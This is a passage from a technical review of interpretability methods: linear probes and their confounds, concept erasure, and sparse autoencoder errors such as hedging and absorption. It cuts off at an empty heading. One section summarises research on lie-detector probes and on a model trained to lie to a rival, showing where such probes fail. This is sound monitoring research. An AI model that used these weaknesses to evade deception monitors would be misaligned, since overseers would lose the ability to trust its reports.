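If two units are identical, a probe gives the same output and has the same L1 penalty whether it puts a weight of 1 on one unit or 0.5 on both. The ridge penalty is 1 for the single weight and 0.5 for the split, so ridge regression divides the weight equally. Suppose two units with variance 1 correlate at 0.98 with each other, and at 0.50 and 0.49 with a label of variance 1. A least-squares probe with an L1 penalty gives the second unit a weight of zero, however weak the penalty. If the correlations with the label were 0.49 and 0.50 in another sample, the probe would use only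 the second unit. A ridge probe with λ = n gives the units weights of about 0.17 and 0.16 in the first sample, and these would swap in the second.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters for a published claim. Gao and others reported in 2025 that a tiny fraction of a language model's neurons predict whether it will invent facts, and influence whether it does. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on three sets of questions in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons. They sampled ten answers per question and kept only the questions that the model always or never answered correctly. They fitted a logistic probe with an L1 penalty and counted every neuron with a nonzero weight as a hallucination neuron.

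The probes worked on at least two of the three question sets. Given one question of each kind, they ranked the two correctly 81% of the time on general trivia, 97% on biomedical questions and 63% on questions from web searches. For the trivia set, Cavus and colleagues did the checks in the table on a second run, which selected ten units instead of nine.

| Question set | Units selected | Units correlated above 0.7 with an unselected unit | Jaccard similarity across resampled data | Share also top-ranked by an L2 probe |
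|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The L2 penalty in the last column is the ridge penalty applied to a logistic probe. Of the 22 selected units, 19 had a close substitute that the probe had left out. A Jaccard similarity of 0.47 means that two lists of ten units share about six. The selection was therefore far from random, but the other four or so units in each list depended on which questions were in the sample.

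Probes that used different units also detected much the same thing. The lists of units for biomedical questions and web searches did not overlap, yet the probe trained on web searches ranked biomedical questions correctly 81% of the time. The information is evidently available from many combinations of units, so a short list of weights is weak evidence of how many units carry it. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings, where a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal present in many channels.

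Switching off the nine units selected in the first trivia run lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Switching off random units from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the selected units. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected units influence the model's answers but are not the only place the signal is found. They did not switch off the correlated substitutes, which would have tested more directly whether the selected units are special.

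## Telling a feature apart from what correlates with it

A probe can predict a label accurately by detecting a different property that correlates with it. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, and that 95% of the true ones but only 5% of the false ones are well written. A probe that detects only the quality of the writing classifies 95% of the statements correctly. It also scores 95% on held-out statements from the same dataset, because the same correlation holds there. On statements where truth and writing quality are unrelated, its accuracy falls to 50%.

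A probe fitted to truth labels can rely more on a correlate of truth than on truth itself. Suppose the activations allow a readout of truth that is right 90% of the time and a readout of writing quality that is never wrong, with independent errors. The best combination of the two for predicting the truth labels can then give more weight to writing quality.

### Control tasks

Researchers worried early on that a probe with many parameters could learn almost any labelling of its training data, whether or not the network represents the labelled property. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, fitted probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred.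 A probe can reproduce such labels only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slight advantage on the real task may have come from memorisation. Linear probes were 0.6 percentage points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

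*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these control tasks may be too simple to compare with the real task. In a control task, "love" is either always a noun or always a verb, but in English it can be both.

Control tasks also do not detect correlates. The writing probe from the opening example would do badly on random labels, so it would have high selectivity even though it does not read truth. If the target property has a readable correlate, high selectivity does not show that the representation encodes the target, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it as a sign that it does.

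A researcher who suspects a particular correlate can design a control for it. In the reasoning experiments of Mehrafarin and Konstas, activation vectors from early in a chain of reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe trained to predict success could have detected only a vector's position in the chain. To test this, they shuffled the success labels among vectors from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. They compared the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes had higher AUROCs than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen. Position alone cannot explain this difference, but another property that varies among vectors at the same position still could.

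### Probes trained on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from correlates. They fitted linear probes for 148 kinds of object to the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. To fit the horse probe, for example, they used 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then ran the probe on more images without horses until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing a horse. Finally, they fitted a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses.

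The second kind of probe was trained without the target object but still detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The mean cosine similarity between the weight vectors of the two kinds of probe was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, which often occur in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations.

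However, the choice of images could explain part of this result. If the first probe picked up only horses and random noise, its false positives would be images whose noise happened to point along the probe's direction. A second probe fitted to those images would then recover much of that direction even without a correlate.

Their alignment metrics provide more direct evidence. Hard accuracy is accuracy on images whose background has been replaced with a random one. The segmentation score is the share of positive contributions to a probe's output that comes from the part of the image showing the object. The table gives averages over five runs. The probes in the last row learned to predict the object's outline instead of its presence.

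| | Normal accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Pattern (difference of means) | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| Probe fitted to object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 |

The ordinary probes did little better than chance when the background was random, though some of the drop may be due to the edited images looking unnatural. Patterns did slightly worse, as expected, because they include a share of every correlated feature. Fitting probes to outlines gave the best hard accuracy, but it requires a labelled outline for every training image and only works for properties that have a location.

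A third metric, augmentation robustness, measures how little a probe's reading changes, relative to the total change in the activations, when one flips an image, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces its background. All the methods scored above 0.9, but a random direction in the high-dimensional activation space would also score close to 1, because it is nearly perpendicular to any given change. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a probe reads the right feature.

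### Truth probes when the correlation is reversed

Researchers can generate text in which a feature and its suspected correlate no longer occur together. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this for linear probes meant to detect lies. Three language models answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and in a role, such as a flat-earther, assigned by a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant.

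In this dataset, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. They therefore also placed the true and the false answer to each question after the same role prompt. Three further tests reversed the usual relation between truth and one other property:

- Likelihood: example questions with wrong answers made a false answer more probable than a true one.
- Persona belief: the system prompt described a character who privately held a false belief, but did not ask the model to express it.
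- Compliance: the prompt asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the correct answer came in round brackets while the wrong one came in square brackets.

The table shows AUROCs for five probes in Llama 3.3 70B. Von Klinski and colleagues introduced the probe in the last row, and the others follow earlier designs.

| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Same role prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
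|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements, plus answers under instructions to be wrong | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

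Of the nine earlier probes tested, eight scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on compliance. The ninth scored 0.96 but ranked every pair in the persona-belief test in the wrong order.

A probe can respond to truth and still score near 0 on the compliance test. Suppose its reading rises by a when an answer is true and by b when it is compliant. Every answer in the test is either true or compliant, never both, so the AUROC is 1 if a is larger and 0 if b is larger, however small the difference. Estimating a and b separately requires at least one more kind of answer, such as one that is both true and compliant.

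The new probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since its training data included false answers that were both likely and compliant. Its score of 0.98 with the same role prompt is more informative, because its training data contained no such roles. But a probe can still rely on unknown correlates after the known ones have been ruled out. In another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored near-perfectly on all three reversed tests but only 0.17 with the same role prompt.

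If two labels agree on every training example, the data cannot determine which of them a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this case in a game where the prompt gives a language model a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. The true value and the required answer are therefore always the same in conversations with allies and opposite in conversations with rivals. Jayabahu fitted truth probes to conversations with allies in a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards and lied to the rival every time. In conversations with rivals, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value and therefore 0.994 for the required answer.

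The truth was still linearly readable despite the low score. Probes fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. These probes had about twice as much training data, and they may have read a copy of the value stated in the prompt, so their result does not show that the model had a belief about that value.

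High accuracy on the ally conversations does not establish which feature a probe detects. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes under the same prompt, one fitted to that prompt and the other to a different prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on rival conversations the first probe's AUROC for truth was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986.

There may also be more than one truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some truth directions work across all domains while others are specific to one. If so, a probe that passes tests in one domain could still fail in another.

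### Partial correlation

When new data are impractical, one can adjust for a correlate that is already measured. The partial correlation of x and y given z is the correlation between what remains of x and y after subtracting the best linear prediction of each from z. It equals

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose a probe's output x correlates at 0.6 with truth y and at 0.8 with writing quality z, and that truth and writing quality correlate at 0.75. The numerator of the partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so writing quality accounts for the entire linear relation between the probe's output and truth.

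Partial correlation works only if z is measured accurately. If the researcher's ratings correlate at 0.9 with the actual quality of the writing, and their errors are random, the correlations with the ratings are 0.72 and 0.675. The partial correlation is then 0.22 instead of 0, so the probe appears to detect some truth. The method does not correct at all for a correlate that nobody has measured.

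Adjusting for the wrong variable can also create a correlation between unrelated features. Suppose truth and good writing are uncorrelated, but people share true statements and well-written statements more often, so each correlates at 0.6 with sharing. The partial correlation of truth and good writing given sharing is −0.36/0.64 ≈ −0.56. A researcher therefore needs some idea of what causes what before deciding which variables to adjust for.

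### Linear erasure

Subtracting the best linear prediction from z also works on whole activation vectors, but it requires the value of z for every input. Linear erasure instead estimates this value from the activations. The standard method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. It makes the covariance between every unit and a label z zero while changing the activations as little as possible. For a single label,

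r(h) = h − c × (cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − E[h])) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c), with c = Cov(h, z)

The last factor is the output of the least-squares probe for z, rescaled, and c points along the pattern. LEACE therefore measures the label with the filter and subtracts the result along the pattern.

If a yes-or-no label has zero covariance with the activations, the average activation vector is the same in both classes. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is true exactly when no linear predictor of the label does better than a constant under any convex loss, including squared and logistic loss. The proof that equal averages rule out a better linear predictor is short. With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average output on that class. A linear predictor's average output on a class is its output at the class's average activation vector. When both classes have the same average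 vector, a constant predictor that always gives that output therefore does at least as well as the linear one.

LEACE's guarantee does not cover non-linear predictors. If a unit is 0 when a feature is absent and equally often −1 or 1 when it is present, the unit's average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. Squaring the unit's value then recovers the feature perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is generally intractable to prevent every non-linear predictor from recovering a feature without destroying other information.

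The guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the erasure. On those data, a fully fitted linear probe outputs a constant by construction. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that an AUROC of 0.5 on the same data is therefore no evidence about new data.

Erasure treats overlap between directions differently from correlation between features. With the earlier directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and uncorrelated features, ablating the first direction leaves only (0, 0.8f₂), whereas LEACE leaves (0.6f₂, 0.8f₂), which contains all of the second feature. If the directions are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the features each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5, erasing the first feature with LEACE also removes the part of the second that is linearly predictable from it, leaving (0, f₂ − 0.5f₁). The second feature loses a quarter of its variance, even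 though the directions are perpendicular.

SPLICE, introduced by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, reduces some of this damage. It is designed to erase one label while keeping the covariance between the activations and a second label unchanged. In the example, it can rescale f₂ − 0.5f₁ but cannot restore what is missing. They prove that a linear classifier refitted without a penalty makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. SPLICE helps when the later weights are fixed, as they usually are in experiments on language models, or when the refitted classifier has a penalty.

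He and colleagues prove a stricter limit. Suppose well-written and badly written statements have the same average activation vector among true statements, and likewise among false ones. In the opening example, 95% of well-written statements are true but only 5% of badly written ones are. The gap between the average vectors of well-written and badly written statements is then 0.9 times the gap between those of true and false statements. If erasure makes the writing-quality gap zero, the truth gap must be zero too. Whenever two labels are associated, an eraser that removes one overall must therefore either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the erased label linearly readable within some group.

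In four image models, He and colleagues observed such leftovers after LEACE. The erased attribute remained readable among images with the same task label. They also propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each group. On chest X-rays, using LEACE to erase signs of a chest tube, a common treatment for collapsed lungs, made detection of the condition less accurate. The variant recovered most of the lost accuracy. It keeps the overall association, so it suits a researcher who wants to know what can be learned about writing from the activations beyond what truth already implies.

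The same limit may explain an earlier result by Belrose and colleagues. They erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict professions from the representations. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier after the erasure, the gap rose to 0.158, as we would expect if gender was still readable within professions.

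### Interventions and their own confounds

None of these methods shows whether the network uses a feature, which only an intervention can test. Belrose and colleagues, for example, used a method called LEACE to erase parts of speech from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random dimensions did not change it. An older erasure method that does not adjust for correlations between units raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods prevent a linear classifier from detecting parts of speech, so about 1.5 bits of the older method's increase came from damage to other information. Some of LEACE's increase may also come from removing features that correlate with parts of speech.

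Directional ablation has a similar problem because it usually changes activations more than erasure requires. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a steering vector is a special case of LEACE when the activations have mean zero, every unit has variance 1 and no two units correlate, but real activations rarely meet these conditions. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that removing an object or style from image generators also degraded other concepts, particularly those that were correlated with the target or whose directions were not perpendicular to it.

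If two properties correlate in the data used to compute a steering direction, steering along that direction can change both. Adding αv to the activations changes the reading along any other direction w by α(v·w). In the opening example, truth and writing correlate at 0.9, so the difference of means for truth is the truth direction plus 0.9 times the writing direction. If later layers use only the writing, steering along this vector still changes the output, almost as strongly as steering along the writing direction. The intervention shows that the network uses something along the vector, but not that it uses truth. A better test would also steer along the writing direction alone, and check after each edit which of the two properties had changed.

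Different probes can also depend on the same correlate. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which latents contribute to probes for toxicity, truthfulness, sentiment and reasoning in Gemma-2-2B. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but reconstructs the outputs of the network's computations instead of its activations. Using 100 prompts, they fitted a regression for each probe to predict its score from the set of active latents. Two latents had negative coefficients for toxicity and positive ones for truthfulness. Palit and colleagues suggest that these latents respond to neutral, factual language, which is a stylistic property like good writing.

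The probe directions show no sign of this. No two had a cosine above 0.069 in absolute value, but Palit and colleagues had first applied a procedure that makes directions perpendicular, so the low cosines are weak evidence about the model. The regression coefficients are also uncertain, because each regression had as many candidate latents as prompts. These coefficients show only that the latents predict the scores.

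Palit and colleagues did intervene on groups of latents. Ablating the latents that contributed to the toxicity probe but not to the most likely next token lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed that token. Ablating those that contributed only to the next token changed it every time but hardly affected the probe. This separation is partly a result of the method, since they sorted the latents by their estimated contributions to these two outcomes. The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Ablating the latents specific to the probe changed the next token on 25% of prompts, and ablating those that contributed to both outcomes lowered the score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the token on 67%. The most likely next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, because an ablation can change the probabilities of other words, or the text that follows, without changing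 that token.

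## How correlated features distort sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has to work out from the activations alone which features exist, and correlations between features can mislead it.

If two features always fire together with the same strength, a sparse autoencoder cannot recover their separate directions, because the activations only ever contain the sum, w₁ + w₂. One latent with that direction reconstructs the activations exactly, but so do two latents with directions w₁ and w₂, or any other two directions with the same sum. These solutions all have the same reconstruction error, and a preference for few active latents favours the single latent. More data helps only if it includes inputs on which one feature occurs without the other.

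Most related features sometimes occur separately, so the data contain evidence of their individual directions. Sparse autoencoders can still learn the wrong directions, because mixtures of the true directions often score better on the training objective.

### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. They call it hedging when such an SAE mixes correlated features into one latent.

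The simplest case has one latent and two features with perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose the second feature occurs only with the first, as "is a dog" occurs only with "is an animal". The first occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. A tied SAE without constants reads the activations along a direction v of length 1 and rebuilds them as (v·h)v. Its squared error on an input is ‖h‖² − (v·h)². Since ‖h‖² does not depend on v, the best v is the one that maximises

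E[(v·h)²] = vᵀ E[hhᵀ] v

E[hhᵀ] is the second-moment matrix, which is the covariance matrix without the averages subtracted. In coordinates along w₁ and w₂, its rows are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). The diagonal entries are how often each feature occurs, and the off-diagonal entries are how often both occur together. The best v is the matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction it stretches most, and is proportional to w₁ + 0.30w₂.

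| Direction of the latent | Error when only the first feature occurs | Error when both occur | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| w₁ + 0.30w₂, scaled to length 1 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The mixed latent has a small error on the common inputs but greatly reduces the error on the rarer ones, which lowers the average error by 30%. If the first feature occurs alone on 10% of inputs and both occur on 30%, the share of w₂ rises to 0.85. If the first never occurs alone, the share is 1, and the latent is the sum from the impossible case. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for both sets of frequencies and found that its only minimum was at a mixture each time. Adding an L1 penalty on the latent's strength barely moved the minimum.

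Most SAEs also have a decoder constant, which changes the answer when the second feature can occur alone. Suppose the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when the first feature is present. The best constant is then the average activation vector without the first feature, and the best decoder direction is the difference between the averages with and without it:

d = w₁ + [P(f₂ given f₁) − P(f₂ without f₁)] w₂

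This matches the pattern from the analysis of probes, in which a probe includes a share of every correlated feature. Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on four versions of the data, with the first feature present in a quarter of inputs.

| Relation between the features | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | Share of w₂ in the formula | Latent after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | w₁ only |
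| Second only with first | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | w₁ plus about a quarter of w₂ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | w₁ plus some w₂, or w₁ only with a strong L1 penalty |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | w₁ minus some w₂ |

In the independent case, the constant contained 0.2 of w₂, as the formula predicts. In the second row, the trained share is slightly above 0.2 because the encoder also reads the second feature, so the latent fires more strongly when both features are present. The eigenvector calculation includes this effect and gives 0.24.

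The L1 penalty helps only with positive correlation. In that case, a latent that includes some w₂ also fires weakly when the second feature occurs alone, which increases the penalty. The mixture causes no extra firing if the second feature never occurs alone or if the latent's share of w₂ is negative, so a stronger penalty did not remove the mixture in those two cases. With a second latent, the SAE learned the true directions of the positively correlated and the anti-correlated features.

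### Absorption

When one feature (the child) occurs only with another (the parent), giving the SAE a latent for each leads to a different error, called absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes it with the parent feature "starts with S" and the child feature "is the word *short*". On the word "short", the SAE can activate one latent instead of two by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and keeping the "starts with S" latent inactive.

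They prove that this saving costs nothing in reconstruction. Let the encoder vectors be w₁ − δw₂ and w₂, and the decoder directions w₁ and w₂ + δw₁, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If only the parent is present, the latents have strengths 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is w₁. If both are present, the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

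The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total strength on inputs with both features falls from 2 to 1 as δ increases, or to √2 if the SAE must keep its decoder directions at length 1. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't favour the correct solution, and any penalty on activity favours full absorption.

Absorption can reverse the sign of the measured correlation between two features. In one toy model, the parent feature occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, with a phi coefficient of 0.40 and perpendicular directions. After full absorption, the parent's latent fires only on the 20% of inputs that contain the parent without the child, so it never fires with the child's latent. The phi coefficient between the latents is −0.11, and the cosine of their decoder directions is 0.71. A researcher who studied only the latents would wrongly conclude that the two features have similar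 directions and never occur together.

Chanin and colleagues found a real example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's cosine, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly. Ablating it affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect.

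To measure how common absorption is, they looked for words that a probe classified correctly but that did not activate the main latents for the letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had a small positive cosine similarity with the probe and clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. The count misses cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together. It also covers only first letters, where the parent and child features are unusually easy to identify.

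Distortion can occur without a strict hierarchy. When the child feature occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise, the parent's latent fired with strength 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Preference for few active latents |
| Relation required | Any correlation | A hierarchy, or nearly one |
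| Effect of a wider SAE | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Encoder and decoder | Both contain the same mixture | They differ: the parent's encoder vector subtracts the child, and the child's decoder direction adds the parent |

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They are trained to reconstruct the activations from the first few latents alone, from a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full SAE, with the errors of all these groups added together. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is not, turning off "starts with S" on the word "short" makes the first group's reconstruction worse, so training discourages absorption. But the first group is also a very narrow SAE, so its latents hedge.

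### How much language model SAEs hedge

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by how an SAE's existing latents change when new ones are added. If an old latent contains part of a feature and a new latent takes over that feature, the old latent should lose that part. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training both the original and the enlarged version on the same tokens. They then took the difference between each old latent's decoder directions in the two versions. The hedging degree is the average length of that difference's projection onto the span of the 64 new decoder directions, minus the average length of its projection onto the span of 64 random directions. They used the decoder because absorption doesn't change a parent latent's decoder direction.

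In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree fell as width increased. It was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it stayed above zero at every width tested. The number of active latents and the choice of layer affected the hedging degree much less than width did.

The way the value changes with width is better evidence than the fact that it does not reach zero. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because trained latents lie along directions in which activations vary, and accidental differences between two training runs probably do too. Some of the small value at 65,536 latents could therefore be noise.

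In one case study, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE that had 8,192. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. Among the original latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use for style sheets and other linked files. This looks like the hierarchical case in the toy model, where a general latent contains part of a more specific feature.

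### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still hedge if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) varied L0, the average number of active latents per input, on data where they knew the correct L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five features in perpendicular directions, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated among themselves. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then initialized another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four features each gained a positive component of the feature they correlated with, but no component of each other. When the correlations were negative instead, the component was negative too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso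 point out that unrelated topics are mutually exclusive throughout language, so a latent for French poetry could contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

A larger model had 50 features with random correlations, 11 of them active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all the directions. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of directions. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE still reconstructed the activations better than an SAE with the true directions, with a squared error of 2.73 compared to 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct SAE.

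Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct solution isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. The resulting wrong latents are also hard to correct. An SAE whose L0 was gradually raised from 2 to 11 still had many of them at the end, while one whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

One proposed measure for real models is the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that contain parts of the same features overlap more, and in the 50-feature model this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 32,768 latents, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. The latents were also most useful for predicting labelled properties at about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The SAEs in the study of effective interference had an L0 of about 40, so some of the overlap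 between latents that fired together there may have come from this kind of mixing, although those SAEs were for a smaller model.

The method treats overlap between latents as a sign of error, which suits the perpendicular features of these toy models. But correlated features can have directions that overlap, as the months did in the bag-of-words autoencoder. The SAE could then misrepresent these features at the L0 with the lowest average cosine. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, since the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 in one layer of Gemma.

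### When recovery is guaranteed

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which an SAE provably finds every feature. The main condition limits how often features occur together. For every pair of the n features, the share of the rarer feature's inputs that also contain the other feature (the overlap coefficient) must be much smaller than 1/√n.

They also assume that each input contains at most a small, fixed number of features, that feature values are positive and not too small, and that the directions are nearly perpendicular. These conditions make the features identifiable, meaning that any other set of directions that meets the conditions and fits the data is essentially the same set or splits some features into parts.

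The guarantee for training covers a simplified algorithm that sets each latent's constant so that the latent fires at a chosen rate. It further assumes that the feature directions are random, the features occur about equally often, there are more latents than features, and the latents' outputs are so small that each latent learns independently of the others.

The proof shows that low co-occurrence is sufficient for recovery. The evidence that recovery fails above the threshold is a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active on each input. The share of features the SAE recovered fell sharply as the largest co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

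The condition is strict. With 16,384 features, 1/√n is 0.8%, so any feature present on more than 0.8% of inputs violates it, even if it is independent of all the others. A parent and its child also violate it, because their overlap coefficient is 1. But in the 50-feature model, the SAE with the right L0 learned every direction even though the condition didn't hold. An average of 11 of the 50 features were active, so at least one pair must have had an overlap coefficient of 0.20 or more, above the threshold of 0.14. This result doesn't contradict the simulation, which used a different training method, but it does show that 1/√n isn't a general limit for SAEs.

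### Synthetic benchmarks and the audit of existing ones

Toy models with only a few features are far from realistic and hard to compare with each other. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore provides a standard dataset with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active on each input.

To generate correlated firing, they draw one number per feature from a joint normal distribution with a chosen correlation matrix. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the feature fires at its intended frequency. The correlations come from 25 shared random factors that influence all the features to different degrees, which avoids storing a correlation for every pair. They then impose hierarchies on 10,880 of the features by switching off any child feature whose parent isn't firing and allowing at most one child of each parent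 to fire.

The thresholds weaken the correlations considerably. Suppose two features each fire on 1% of inputs and their underlying values correlate at 0.5. They then fire together on about 0.13% of inputs, which is 13 times as often as chance, but their phi coefficient is only 0.12.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features. They expect the same to be true of SAEs trained on language models. They scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature by F1, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best type, Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88, while logistic probes averaged 0.974. The probes had labels and covered the 4,096 most frequent features, so the two scores aren't fully comparable. But all the features are linear directions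 by construction, so non-linear features can't explain why the SAEs fell short.

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of any type but recovered features poorly. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as expected if the SAEs were hedging.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used this dataset to audit SAEBench, the standard set of tests for language model SAEs. Two of its tests measure whether ablating a few latents affects only one concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents that matter most to a probe for one class and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for other classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) fits a probe to data in which two concepts always occur together, ablates the latents for the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

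Chanin concludes that nobody should use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs. Across 35 synthetic SAEs, with the usual 10 latents ablated, TPP scores had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how closely the latents matched the true directions. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents ablated but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 ablated, SCR scored an SAE built from the true features lower than 11 of the trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as the SAEs trained.

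The most reliable test uses 113 datasets to measure how well a few latents predict labelled properties. Even this test could not reliably distinguish SAEs of the same type with slightly different settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a version of it to support their claim that an L0 of about 200 works best. The audit did not cover the measure of absorption. Chanin co-wrote the papers on hedging, absorption and L0 and helped create the synthetic dataset, so much of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators.

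### Wider SAEs, weighted losses and penalties on overlap

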